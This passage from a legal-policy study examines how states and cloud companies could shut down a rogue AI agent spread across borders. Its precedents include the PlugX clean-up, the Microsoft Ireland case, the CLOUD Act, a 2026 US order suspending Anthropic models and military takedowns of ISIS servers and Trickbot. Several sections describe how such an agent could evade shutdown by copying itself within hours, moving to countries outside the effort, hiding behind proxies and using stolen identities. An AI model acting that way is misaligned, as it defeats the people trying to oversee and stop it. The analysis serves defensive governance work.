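PlugX had a built-in delete command, which the server could send as the same reply to every machine. The command made PlugX stop running and remove its files and the registry entries that started it. It did not clean infected USB drives, so the worm could return the next time somebody opened one.

Sekoia also worked out a more thorough method, which took six replies. These replies made the malware write Sekoia's own clean-up program to a file on the computer and run it. The program removed PlugX from the computer and from any infected drive then plugged in. It also moved the user's files out of the folder where the worm had hidden them, and deleted the copies of documents that the worm had collected for theft. Aimé and Meslay call this method "very intrusive".

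In the podcast episode *CISA takes a victory lap, PlugX removal* (Guerrero-Saade, Raiu and Naraine), the security researcher Costin Raiu asks whether the police who ran the clean-up program or the company that wrote it would be legally responsible if it crashed a machine. He finds the delete command easier to defend because the malware already contained it. That difference is real but small, since the police choose to send something to a stranger's computer in both cases. The stronger objection to the clean-up program is that it rearranges the owner's files. It could also destroy evidence, because the collected documents may be the best record of what the spies wanted.

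### Sovereign disinfection

Sekoia could have sent the delete command to every machine that called. Because of the legal problems, it left the decision to each country's police, cybersecurity agency or computer emergency team, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection". It worked like this:

1. Sekoia gave a country's authorities its data on infections that appeared to be there.
2. If the authorities wanted a clean-up, they sent back a list of networks they approved. The list could name whole autonomous systems, which are large groups of addresses under one operator, such as an internet provider, or only particular addresses.
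3. The authorities then had access for three months. Whenever an infected machine called from an approved network, the server answered with the delete command or the clean-up program.

Sekoia built a website for this in a week. An official could log in, see how many infections there were, select networks and start the clean-up. The country also chose the method, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign mainly used the delete command.

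Legally, the clean-up can be seen as each state cleaning machines on its own territory with a borrowed tool, or as French authorities acting abroad with consent. The distinction matters little because the *Tallinn Manual* accepts both.

### The French operation and the American warrants

Sekoia made its offer public in April 2024. The Paris prosecutor's office opened a preliminary investigation into the botnet, which included several thousand machines in France, and the clean-up began on 18 July. Europol offered Sekoia's method to partner countries. In its first days the operation helped about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria, according to The Hacker News (2024).

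The United States joined on 28 August, when a judge in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants under the botnet clause of Rule 41. Each warrant lasted about two weeks. The FBI used only the delete command, after confirming in tests that it did not affect legitimate files. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department.

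Unlike in the Emotet case, the FBI sent the command itself, working with a French agency that had access to the PlugX server. France therefore helped to alter thousands of computers in the United States without breaching American sovereignty.

The American government had agreed to the clean-up, but the computers' owners had not. The FBI planned to notify them afterwards through their internet providers. In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, from December 2024, the FBI justified the delay on the grounds that publicity could let the hackers change the malware. That reason is weak in this case because Sekoia had described the delete command publicly in April, the French had announced their operation in July, and the hackers no longer had the server.

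### How far consent reached

Most countries with infected machines never took up Sekoia's offer:

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Had infected machines | More than 170 |
| Asked for Sekoia's data | 34 |
| Expressed interest in a clean-up | 22 |
| Carried one out | 10 |

Sekoia counted 59,475 clean-up messages sent by the server to 5,539 addresses. That is about eleven messages per address, perhaps because many machines shared an address or because USB drives reinfected some of them, so neither figure is the number of machines cleaned. The 5,539 addresses are equal to about 6% of the number that contacted the server on a typical day in early 2024. If the total includes American addresses, roughly 1,300 were in the other nine countries.

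Sekoia was not surprised, because the countries that asked for a clean-up "were not the most infected ones" and some approved only certain networks. Twelve countries expressed interest but did not go ahead, and their reasons are not publicly known. Some may have lacked a suitable power under their own law, as the head of Germany's federal police thought he did in the Emotet case.

The first deletions came three months after the public offer and ten months after Sekoia took over the server. The American part ended almost six months later. Paganini (2024) reports in *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* that even permission from every country would not have eliminated the worm, because no command can reach an offline computer or an unplugged USB drive. Infected drives also cross borders, so a country that cleaned its machines could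 be reinfected from one that did not.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, Raiu's co-host, finds the procedure disproportionate. One command from one address could have cleaned every machine that contacted it, and he complains of "mountains of process" to find out where each victim was and which country had jurisdiction over it. He would rather have governments approve such harmless clean-ups in advance. His complaint has some merit, since the command was safer than the Emotet uninstaller, which no government is known to have protested.

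PlugX was an espionage tool, and some of the infected machines were in countries that would be suspicious of any Western operation. TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* lists China and Iran among the eight worst-affected countries. If a server under French control had sent commands to government computers in Tehran, Iran might not have believed that the commands only deleted malware. Raiu likes the country-by-country approach for a similar reason, and recalls that people were uneasy about the idea of Dutch police cleaning computers in the United States.

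PlugX is only modest evidence that international law requires consent for such deletions. Sekoia chose the procedure before any state was involved, and a private company that sends commands to strangers' computers has to worry about hacking laws as well as sovereignty. The states that joined may have thought consent was legally necessary, or they may just have found it polite and convenient.

### Which country an address is in

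Asking each country for consent works only if someone can tell which country each machine is in. Each call to the server reveals the internet address it came from, but according to the FBI affidavit, an address shows a computer's physical location only "within limits".

A laptop in Serbia may appear to be in Austria if it connects through a VPN, a service that relays its traffic, or through satellite internet. If Austria has approved the VPN company's network, the server will clean the Serbian laptop under Austria's permission. An Austrian laptop that connects through Serbia will stay infected, although Austria wanted it cleaned.

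IP addresses are also a poor way to count machines. An office with 200 computers may have a single address, while one home computer may get a new address every few days. At least 45,000 American addresses contacted the PlugX server between September 2023 and December 2024. Many of those addresses may have belonged to the same computers at different times, so the FBI did not necessarily miss nine machines out of ten.

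The affidavit describes a further check, in which the FBI could use the malware to request each infected computer's address and then send the delete command only to those in the United States. If the FBI sent this request to every infected computer that connected, it was sending commands to computers abroad to find out where they were. It could have avoided most of that by first checking where each connection came from. The request is a very small intrusion, and it resembles the searches for hidden computers that Kerr and Murphy defend.

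Sekoia's lists of approved networks do not remove these errors, but they leave the choice to better-informed officials. Portuguese officials, for example, know which providers serve Portugal, and they take responsibility for the networks they name. Finding the actual machine takes more work. Senki's *PlugX Infections* explains that a network's owner can do it by matching the exact time of a call with its own firewall and address-sharing logs. Those logs are often in the same country as the machine, so foreign police would again need local help.

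An agent on rented servers is easier to locate in one respect, because the hosting company knows which building each server is in. But approving whole autonomous systems would work badly, because a large cloud company may use the same one in many countries. Ireland, for example, would instead have to approve the particular addresses used in Irish data centres.

An agent could also hide its location. Parquet de Paris (2026), the Paris prosecutor's office, announced on 12 March that France, the United States and the Netherlands had acted against SocksEscort, a criminal proxy service. Proxies pass on a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else. An agent in Kenya that used one could appear to be in Germany, and police might then get permission from Germany to delete something in Kenya. Germany has no power to give that permission, even if the mistake was honest.

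### An agent that moves within the hour

Deleting PlugX took seconds once an infected machine contacted the server, and most of the delay came from getting permission. Permission covered whole networks, so for three months after a country approved a network, the server could clean any infected machine that contacted it from there, including one infected the day before.

If Ireland and Germany had both approved action on the relevant networks, police would not need new permission when a copy of an agent moved from one to the other. Police with approvals from all four countries could have followed the under-three-hour chain of copies in the experiment by Air and colleagues. Police who started asking after the first copy appeared, and got answers as quickly as Sekoia did, would have waited months. The procedure could therefore work against a fast agent only if states agreed to it before the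 agent appeared.

Even then, PlugX was an unusually easy target, because nobody was defending the botnet. When the FBI disrupted another Chinese botnet, of more than 200,000 devices, the hackers tried to stop the operation, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. A rogue agent might resist too. It would also probably have no delete command, so states would have to approve a program that police had written, a kind of method the PlugX campaign mostly avoided. Guerrero-Saade and colleagues discuss cloud servers only briefly, but even Guerrero-Saade, who wants less procedure, expects official approval to be much harder to get for cloud servers than for home computers.

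Partial success also achieves less against an agent. Removing PlugX from 6% of the addresses still helps the owners of those computers, but removing 6% of an agent's copies might only delay it by an hour. The agent could also avoid the countries taking part. In July 2024 news reports listed the six countries that had begun cleaning their machines, and an agent that read such a list could rent its next server somewhere else.

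## Orders to the cloud company, from Microsoft Ireland to the CLOUD Act

A cloud company can switch off an agent on its own servers without any police force accessing a computer abroad. If the company's head office is in one country and the server is in another, the head office's state may try to order the shutdown from home. American courts first considered a milder kind of order, which required a company to hand over emails.

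### A warrant for emails in Dublin

On 4 December 2013, James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for the contents of an MSN email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. The government served it on Microsoft at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the emails were in a Dublin data centre run by a wholly owned subsidiary. Microsoft asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered the emails.

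Microsoft acknowledged that staff at some of its American offices could use a program to collect data from any of its servers in the world, so nobody had to go to Dublin to get the emails. Microsoft stored them in Ireland only because of the country the customer had entered when signing up, which the company did not check. The court record did not show the customer's nationality or location, so the customer could have been an American living in New York.

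Francis and then a district judge ruled for the government. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed them in July 2016 in *Microsoft v. United States*.

### Where the seizure takes place

The government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, which makes people produce whatever they control, wherever it is. It later asked the Supreme Court whether a provider must comply by "making disclosure in the United States", as quoted in SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Microsoft Corp*. Francis had likewise reasoned that no American agent would go abroad, that Microsoft would have duties only inside the United States, and that the seizure would happen where officials read the emails.

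The appeals court held that the seizure would take place in Dublin. It reasoned that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which Francis had issued the warrant, mainly protects customers' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy happens where the company obtains the emails. Microsoft would be acting as the government's agent and would have to retrieve the emails from the Dublin data centre. Since Congress had not said that the Act's warrants applied abroad, the warrant could not compel Microsoft to hand them over.

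Judge Gerard Lynch (2016) agreed with the result but thought the government's arguments were stronger than his colleagues allowed. He reasoned that the warrant required a company to disclose emails it could already access, rather than letting police search a building in Ireland, and that American courts had long used subpoenas to make companies produce records from abroad. He also objected that the emails' protection depended on a business decision, since Microsoft could end it by moving them to an American server. He urged Congress to revise the statute.

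The judges were interpreting an American statute, but the same disagreement arises in international law. The United States acts at home if the act of enforcement is the order, but it acts in Ireland, through Microsoft, if the act is the retrieval of the data.

Ireland (2017) filed a brief with the U.S. Supreme Court supporting neither side. It said that foreign courts must respect its sovereignty whether or not it takes part in a case, and that not taking part isn't consent. Ireland preferred a request under its 2001 legal assistance treaty with the United States, and offered to consider one as quickly as possible.

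The brief also mentioned *Walsh v National Irish Bank* (2013), which nobody had cited in the lower courts. In that case, Ireland's Supreme Court held that an Irish court could order an Irish bank to produce records from its branch in the Isle of Man, but only if there was no other way to get them, and only after learning whether the order would break Isle of Man law. The cases differ in that the branch and the bank were a single legal entity, whereas a separate subsidiary ran Microsoft's Dublin data centre. Still, after *Walsh*, Ireland could hardly argue that every such order breaches the sovereignty of the state where the records are.

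### The CLOUD Act

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it. The CLOUD Act became law on 23 March. It requires providers under American jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. As the law firm A&O Shearman explains, the government then obtained a new warrant, and both sides asked the Court to drop the case. The Court did so on 17 April in *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* (2018).

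The US Department of Justice says the Act only restored the practice from before 2016 and gave investigators no new authority. That slightly understates the change, because prosecutors in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the appeals court's ruling was binding, regained a power they had lost. The department also argues that the Budapest Convention requires every party to have this power over providers in its territory. Article 18 of the convention covers data in a person's "possession or control" and does not specify where the data must be, so the American reading is reasonable, but the text does not settle the point.

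The second part of the Act lets the United States make agreements with other governments. According to the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), foreign partners had long complained that legal assistance was too cumbersome. Under such an agreement, British police can send an order straight to an American company. If obeying an American order would break foreign law, the company can use a special procedure in the Act to challenge it, but only if the foreign country has an agreement. Otherwise the company has to rely on comity, the general respect that courts give to other states' laws.

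With a CLOUD Act warrant, American investigators could obtain an agent's files and logs from an American cloud company's servers in several countries at once, without having to ask any of those countries.

### The e-Evidence Regulation and conflicts of law

The European Union has given its own authorities a similar reach. Its e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023, has applied since 18 August 2026. Judges, and in some cases prosecutors, in one member state can send an order directly to a cloud company's office or legal representative in another. The company must produce the data wherever the data is stored. Foreign companies that offer services in the EU have to name a representative there, so the regulation covers the large American providers. Denmark does not take part.

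A company normally has ten days to answer an order, but only eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to life. If an agent shut down a hospital in Munich, German investigators could get the logs of its account in Dublin the same day. To get the contents of files or most traffic data, they would usually have to notify the Irish authorities, who can object on limited grounds. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

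The regulation has been in use for less than four months, so there is little evidence of whether companies meet the deadlines. It covers only criminal cases and provides only for orders to produce or preserve data. Neither kind of order would stop a running agent, nor would a preservation request under the Budapest Convention.

An order to produce data can require something the host state's law forbids. Suppose an agent has put stolen patient records on a server in Dublin. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is not enforceable in itself unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. If the FBI demanded the records under a CLOUD Act warrant, the cloud company could face a European fine for sending them, or an American court could hold it in contempt for refusing. The company might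 avoid this conflict by finding another lawful ground for the transfer.

The agent's weights may contain no personal data, but the EU's Data Act has a comparable rule for other data. It requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining data in the EU where this would conflict with European or national law, with an exception for orders that meet certain conditions. But the EU is poorly placed to object to the American approach in principle, since its own orders also reach data outside Europe. If complying with an EU order would break another country's law, the company can object, and a court in the state that issued the order decides.

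### Ordering a shutdown abroad

The CLOUD Act amended a statute about disclosing and preserving data. It gives courts no power to make a company close an account or shut down a server, so it does not help a state that wants to stop the agent.

An order to shut down a server abroad is also harder to describe as purely domestic than an order to hand over emails. When Microsoft hands over emails, officials receive and read them in the United States. When it shuts down a server in Dublin on American orders, an employee may do so from Redmond, but the whole result is in Ireland. That would be American enforcement on Irish soil under the Second Circuit's reasoning, but still an instruction to an American company about equipment it controls under the US government's. A shutdown is less intrusive than a search in one respect, because it exposes nobody's correspondence, but it may interrupt services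 that people in Ireland use and wipe evidence that Irish police want.

One of the closest precedents is *Google v. Equustek* (2017), in which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. The company had kept selling goods in defiance of Canadian courts, and the majority thought an order limited to Canada would not work. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States. The order still stood in Canada, where Google had a business to protect.

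Several existing laws come closer to a power to stop an agent, though lawmakers wrote none of them for this purpose:

| Law | What it allows | Difficulty with a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| US statutes on fraud and wiretapping | A civil court can order steps to stop an ongoing offence, as in the Coreflood case | They assume a human offender |
| US economic sanctions | The government can forbid American companies to serve a named foreign person | The agent is not a person and may have no owner |
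| US export controls | The government can require a licence before foreigners receive a technology | Renting a server to an agent may not be an export |
| EU Digital Services Act | It sets rules for national orders telling hosts to act against illegal content | The orders may reach no further than is strictly necessary |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market | The developer cannot withdraw copies it does not control |

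Sanctions look the most promising for reaching a server abroad, because they bind American companies wherever they operate. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. But such sanctions require property in which a foreign person has an interest. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable code of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, because nobody could own it. A lawyer could make a similar argument about an agent that nobody controls. The government could more easily sanction whoever released the agent, if it could find them.

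### Ending service under the company's own terms

A cloud company doesn't need any of these laws to switch off its own machine. Its terms normally let it suspend an account that breaks the law or threatens other people's security. When a company does this in Dublin, it is using its rights under a contract, and no state is acting abroad. Irish law still applies to the contract, but the company is unlikely to owe much to a customer that was attacking hospitals.

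The law is less clear when a government is behind the company's decision. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's own if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the FBI warns a company that one of its Dublin accounts is attacking hospitals, the company can still decide for itself what to do, but a threat to prosecute unless it closes the account by the evening is much closer to an order.

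Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, wants governments to settle in advance when a company hosting an agent may step in. Writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, he proposes narrow and reversible measures on the company's own systems, such as revoking access or suspending the agent. Entering a third country's infrastructure would still need a government's authorisation. Reversible measures are also practical, because a cloud company can often pause a virtual machine and save its working memory. The proposal works best when the company knows it is hosting an agent, but the host of a rogue agent may not know.

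### Microsoft's suits against botnets

A company that wants to stop an attack may not own the machines involved. Microsoft has dealt with this for more than a decade by suing the people behind botnets and other malware. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) describes how the suits work. Hogan-Burney was a Microsoft manager and Ramsey is a technology litigator, and both defend the practice.

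Microsoft first maps the domain names and internet addresses that control the malware. It then sues the operators, usually without knowing who they all are, and asks a federal court for an emergency order to disable those addresses or transfer them to Microsoft. After that, it tries to identify and notify the defendants. If they never appear, the court can enter a default judgment. The order works on American infrastructure, but hosts elsewhere generally want direction from a government, so Microsoft has to go through the authorities there.

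One of these suits went badly wrong. In June 2014 Microsoft sued a Kuwaiti, Naser Al Mutairi, and an Algerian, Mohamed Benabdellah, over two families of malware. It also sued Vitalwerks, the Nevada company behind No-IP, a service that gives a fixed web address to computers whose internet address keeps changing. The malware used No-IP addresses to stay in contact with infected machines. A federal judge in Nevada granted the order without first hearing from No-IP, and on 30 June Microsoft took control of more than twenty No-IP domains. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious addresses, but its system could not handle the traffic, and No-IP said millions of innocent users lost service.

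The companies settled in July, and Microsoft said it was confident that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey later wrote that the provider "seemed to have crossed the line into complicit action", which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement. They describe the outage as brief and attribute it to poor implementation of a sound remedy. They add that Microsoft now consults governments, security researchers and infrastructure companies before suing.

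Lubin and Marinotti, the main critics of the practice, object that judges hear only one side and lack the technical knowledge to foresee the damage. They also call the bonds Microsoft posts absurdly low, think the company has little interest in arguing the merits, and worry about foreign relations. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that courts examine sworn evidence and handle complicated technology every day. They consider bonds of $50,000 to $250,000 enough when only criminals use the infrastructure, and argue that waiting for a global system would leave today's victims unprotected.

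The No-IP case supports the critics on harm to third parties. Criminals who stay away from court have little ground to complain about a one-sided hearing, but No-IP's ordinary customers, many of them probably outside the United States, had no chance to object. The defenders are more persuasive on whether to wait for a global system, because it could take many years to arrive.

A cloud company or a hospital could bring such a suit over a rogue agent by naming the unknown people who released it as defendants. The court could then order American companies to cut off the agent's addresses. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey accept that mapping the infrastructure before filing takes time, so the suit would be of little use if the agent changed its addresses every hour.

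### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government cut off customers all over the world through an order to a single company. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

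The government believed somebody had found a way around the safeguards that stopped people using Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Officials exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June. They lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to the technology site 9to5Mac.

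The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which does not readily justify excluding a Canadian civilian.

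It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends text and receives text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that existing law did not cover it. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its replies. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

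Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, finds no law that clearly allowed the government to order the models shut off for Americans too. Export controls concern foreigners, emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to recalling a product. This gap matters less for a rogue agent than for a commercial model, because American police and courts have other powers over computers used in a crime in the United States.

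The order took effect worldwide within hours, and no other state had to agree. It worked because Anthropic still controlled the models' weights, as OpenAI did during the July break-ins.

### Machines that no order reaches

A locally owned hosting company in Kenya can ignore an American court order if it has no staff, property or customers in the United States, so the Kenyan authorities have to act instead. Hijacked home computers have no hosting company, and the internet providers that could disconnect them are usually local businesses too.

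An order to the developer of an open-weight model, or to a site that offers it for download, does not affect the copies an agent already has.

Even a large American company may struggle to find all of an agent's accounts if the agent uses false identities. The agent may hold ten accounts under ten stolen names, and the company may find only the one that somebody complained about. The company could look for accounts that behave alike, but it might then suspend legitimate customers who run similar software. Location data may not help if the company relies on the location that customers enter, as Microsoft did with its email accounts.

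### Who gains from the route, and who objects

The United States gains most, because so many large cloud companies and AI developers are American. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites official European figures that the EU gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. China could presumably use its own companies in the same way. A host state such as Ireland still has power over the data centres on its soil, but a victim state with no large provider of its own has to persuade the company or another government to act.

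European politicians reacted angrily to the June order. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that others can shut off infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. According to The Decoder, the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". These complaints concern dependence and unequal treatment more than any breach of sovereignty. Christakis thinks the order was not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models too, but he criticises a rule that shut out allied security experts and did not cover American criminals.

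An order to stop an agent that is attacking hospitals would probably meet less resistance, at least the first time. But governments that have watched an American company withdraw a service overnight have a reason to move their systems to local providers. Nolan reports that Germany, France and the Netherlands have already taken some public-sector systems off Microsoft. Moves to local providers reduce the number of machines that an American order can switch off.

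## When an intrusion violates sovereignty, from Glowing Symphony to Trickbot

If neither the host state nor the hosting company will switch off an agent, another state may be tempted to break into the server and delete the agent. The American military has done something similar at least twice, to Islamic State's files in 2016 and to the Trickbot botnet in 2020. Governments disagree widely about when such an intrusion violates the host state's sovereignty.

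### Deleting Islamic State's files

In 2016, Islamic State was spreading videos and magazines from hosting services in many countries. NPR reported that an American analyst had noticed that just ten core accounts and servers handled the distribution. Joint Task Force Ares, a unit working with U.S. Cyber Command, planned an operation against them called Glowing Symphony, which received its final authorisation on 8 November.

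The unit got in with phishing emails and concentrated on administrators' accounts, which let it move around the network, open back doors and plant malware on the servers. It then copied data, deleted files and locked Islamic State's media staff out. *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*, from the online casebook of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated centre in Tallinn, adds that the operators later caused faults that looked like ordinary computer trouble, hoping to push the staff towards less secure tools that would reveal their locations.

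Much of this material was on commercial servers in countries that were not war zones. *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017), in the Washington Post, reported that the Pentagon had listed about 35 countries, besides Iraq and Syria, that might be hosting it. Senior officials argued for weeks about whether to tell those countries. The heads of the CIA and the FBI, the Director of National Intelligence and Secretary of State John Kerry wanted to notify them, especially allies. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, the head of Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that they already had the authority to act without notifying them.

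Those who wanted to give notice feared losing other countries' help with policing, intelligence and counterterrorism. One former official asked how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning. The Pentagon insisted the operation would cause no collateral damage. It also feared that a warning would leak, which could alert Islamic State and reveal American methods to other adversaries. Germany was the hardest case because revelations of American spying on Chancellor Angela Merkel had already strained relations.

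These arguments were mostly about diplomacy and secrecy. A declassified briefing by U.S. Cyber Command records "no legal objection" to the proposed courses of action. That could mean the lawyers thought the host states' sovereignty was no obstacle, or that they thought the war against Islamic State justified the operation anyway. The second justification would be hard to apply to a country like Germany, which was not fighting on Islamic State's side.

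*How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) reports that at least one agency formally refused to agree to the plan. A former official called part of the dispute "a classic debate of collect vs destroy", because deleting the accounts would also end the chance to watch them. Police who find a rogue agent must likewise choose between deleting it and continuing to watch it.

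The United States notified about 15 countries and acted in five or six, but no country is publicly known to have consented. The operation began in November instead of late September. About a month later, American intelligence officers concluded that it had little lasting effect, because Islamic State had restored the content or moved it to new servers. The Pentagon still called the operation a success because it counted temporary disruption as success. Such disruption would be less useful against an AI agent that can copy itself to another machine within the hour.

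The military had proposed deleting software abroad before Glowing Symphony. After malware called Agent.btz got into classified American networks in 2008, the military's cyber unit suggested removing it from other networks too, including some in foreign countries. Lawfare recounts that senior officials refused because the malware seemed to be for spying. Volz reports that the Trump administration replaced the rules for such operations in 2018 with classified ones that require less consultation between agencies, partly because of frustration with the 2016 debate.

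### Cyber Command and Trickbot

Trickbot began in 2016 as a program for stealing bank logins and later delivered ransomware. By 2020 it may have infected one to three million devices worldwide, according to *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* (Chesney 2020). That September, attackers apparently used it to carry out a ransomware attack that affected about 400 hospitals and clinics in the United States and Britain. American officials also worried that somebody would use it against election systems in November.

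On 22 September and 1 October, infected computers received a new configuration file through Trickbot's own control system. The file replaced the command server's address with 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself, so the malware tried to get instructions from the machine it was already on. Somebody also flooded Trickbot's records of stolen data with fake entries.

Four American officials told the Washington Post that Cyber Command had acted against Trickbot, though the command declined to comment. Chesney, a law professor, thinks this was the first publicly confirmed case of Cyber Command disrupting a non-state group outside an armed conflict. The disruption was brief because Trickbot had a backup channel, and by mid-October Trickbot seemed to be running fairly normally again. Chesney argues that the military could keep repeating the operation and that the criminals would have to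 spend time and money on each repair.

Police used much the same method on Emotet four months later. Cyber Command did not remove Trickbot from the machines, and the United States is not known to have asked permission from the countries where the machines were. It also could not justify the operation as part of a war with Trickbot's operators.

The operation fits an American policy called "defend forward", which aims to stop malicious cyber activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty* (Goldsmith and Loomis, 2021) notes that this could mean acting inside an adversary's territory or in a neutral third country. The United States maintains that the policy complies with international law, but many other governments have described the law in terms that would make such operations unlawful.

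### The strict view: any unauthorised access

The French armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that "any unauthorised penetration by a State of French systems" may be at least a breach of sovereignty. The African Union went further in January 2024, declaring on behalf of its 55 member states that "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on another state's territory "is unlawful", however small the effects. Both statements are in CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, which collects national positions.

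The African Union also addressed machines that a host state has not cleaned up. It said a state may not exercise enforcement authority on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity coming from there, even if doing so causes no harm. Kenya is a member, so it has in effect already objected to foreign police deleting an agent from a server in Nairobi.

The African Union argues mainly that a rule permitting harmless intrusions would in practice help only the few states able to carry them out. It quotes the International Court of Justice, which warned in 1949 that a similar right of intervention would be "reserved for the most powerful States". The case concerned British warships that had swept mines from Albanian waters without permission. Britain said it was collecting evidence and making a dangerous channel safe, which is close to what a state would say after deleting an agent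 abroad.

The strict view also has a practical argument in its favor. A state that finds an intruder in its systems cannot easily tell what the intruder has left behind or means to do next. Costa Rica made this point in 2023, though it does not treat every intrusion as a breach of sovereignty. Austria gave the example of a foreign ministry that discovers a spy in its network and has to shut the whole system down to clean it. A host state that found Japanese police on a server in its territory would have the same doubts, even if the police had deleted only the agent.

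States do not behave as if they believed this view, which weakens it. Almost every large state spies on foreign networks. When France cleaned up the Retadup worm, it altered hundreds of thousands of computers abroad, apparently without permission from the governments of the countries where they were located. Goldsmith and Loomis also point out that France calls an intrusion a breach of sovereignty without stating outright that such a breach violates international law, and that France has elsewhere called sovereignty a "principle". The African Union does state outright that such intrusions violate international law.

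### Damage and lost function under Tallinn Rule 4

Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual* forbids a state to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The rule does not define a violation, so the commentary gives two tests for remote operations, either of which is enough. The first is the degree of infringement on the target state's territorial integrity, and the second is "interference with or usurpation of inherently governmental functions".

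Under the territorial test, whether an intrusion violates sovereignty depends on its effects. Most of the experts agreed that causing physical damage is a violation. They also agreed that disabling infrastructure sometimes is, but not on how serious the failure must be. They reached no consensus on intrusions with lesser effects, such as planting malware or deleting data without affecting how the computer works. Deleting a rogue agent from a healthy server falls into this disputed category.

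Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed the manual's general approach, and several other European states follow it in part. They still disagree about what counts as enough harm:

- Canada considers that an operation which makes somebody reboot a computer or reinstall its operating system is probably not a breach.
- Costa Rica would count the failure of an operating system or database as a loss of function, even if the hardware is undamaged.
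- Germany accepts that serious software failures may be a breach but excludes negligible ones.
- Denmark says that altering or deleting data may be a breach even if nothing stops working, depending on the nature and scale of the operation.
- Ireland includes interference with data among the effects that may amount to a breach.

New Zealand gives the best reason for having a threshold. Attackers can strike instantly through computers in several countries, so a state that had to get permission from each country could not defend itself. New Zealand therefore thinks that states may take "necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects" against harmful cyber activity. Canada likewise allows defensive measures with negligible effects. Neither statement was written about rogue AI agents, but carefully deleting one would fit both descriptions quite well.

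The Czech Republic argues, less convincingly, that there must be a threshold because police who look at a public website hosted abroad do not breach anyone's sovereignty. But a public website is open to everyone, so even the African Union's rule against *unauthorised* access would not prohibit looking at one.

### Usurping a government function

Under the other test, an intrusion can violate sovereignty without causing damage if it interferes with or usurps a government function. A state *interferes* with a function if, for example, it deletes data that another state needs to hold an election or collect taxes. It *usurps* a function by doing something on another state's territory that only that state may do there.

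In the commentary's example of usurpation, police in one state take over a botnet's command servers in another, without that state's consent, to collect evidence for a prosecution. The experts considered this a breach even if every server kept working, because law enforcement in a territory belongs to the state that governs it. Rule 11 sets out the same limit on enforcement.

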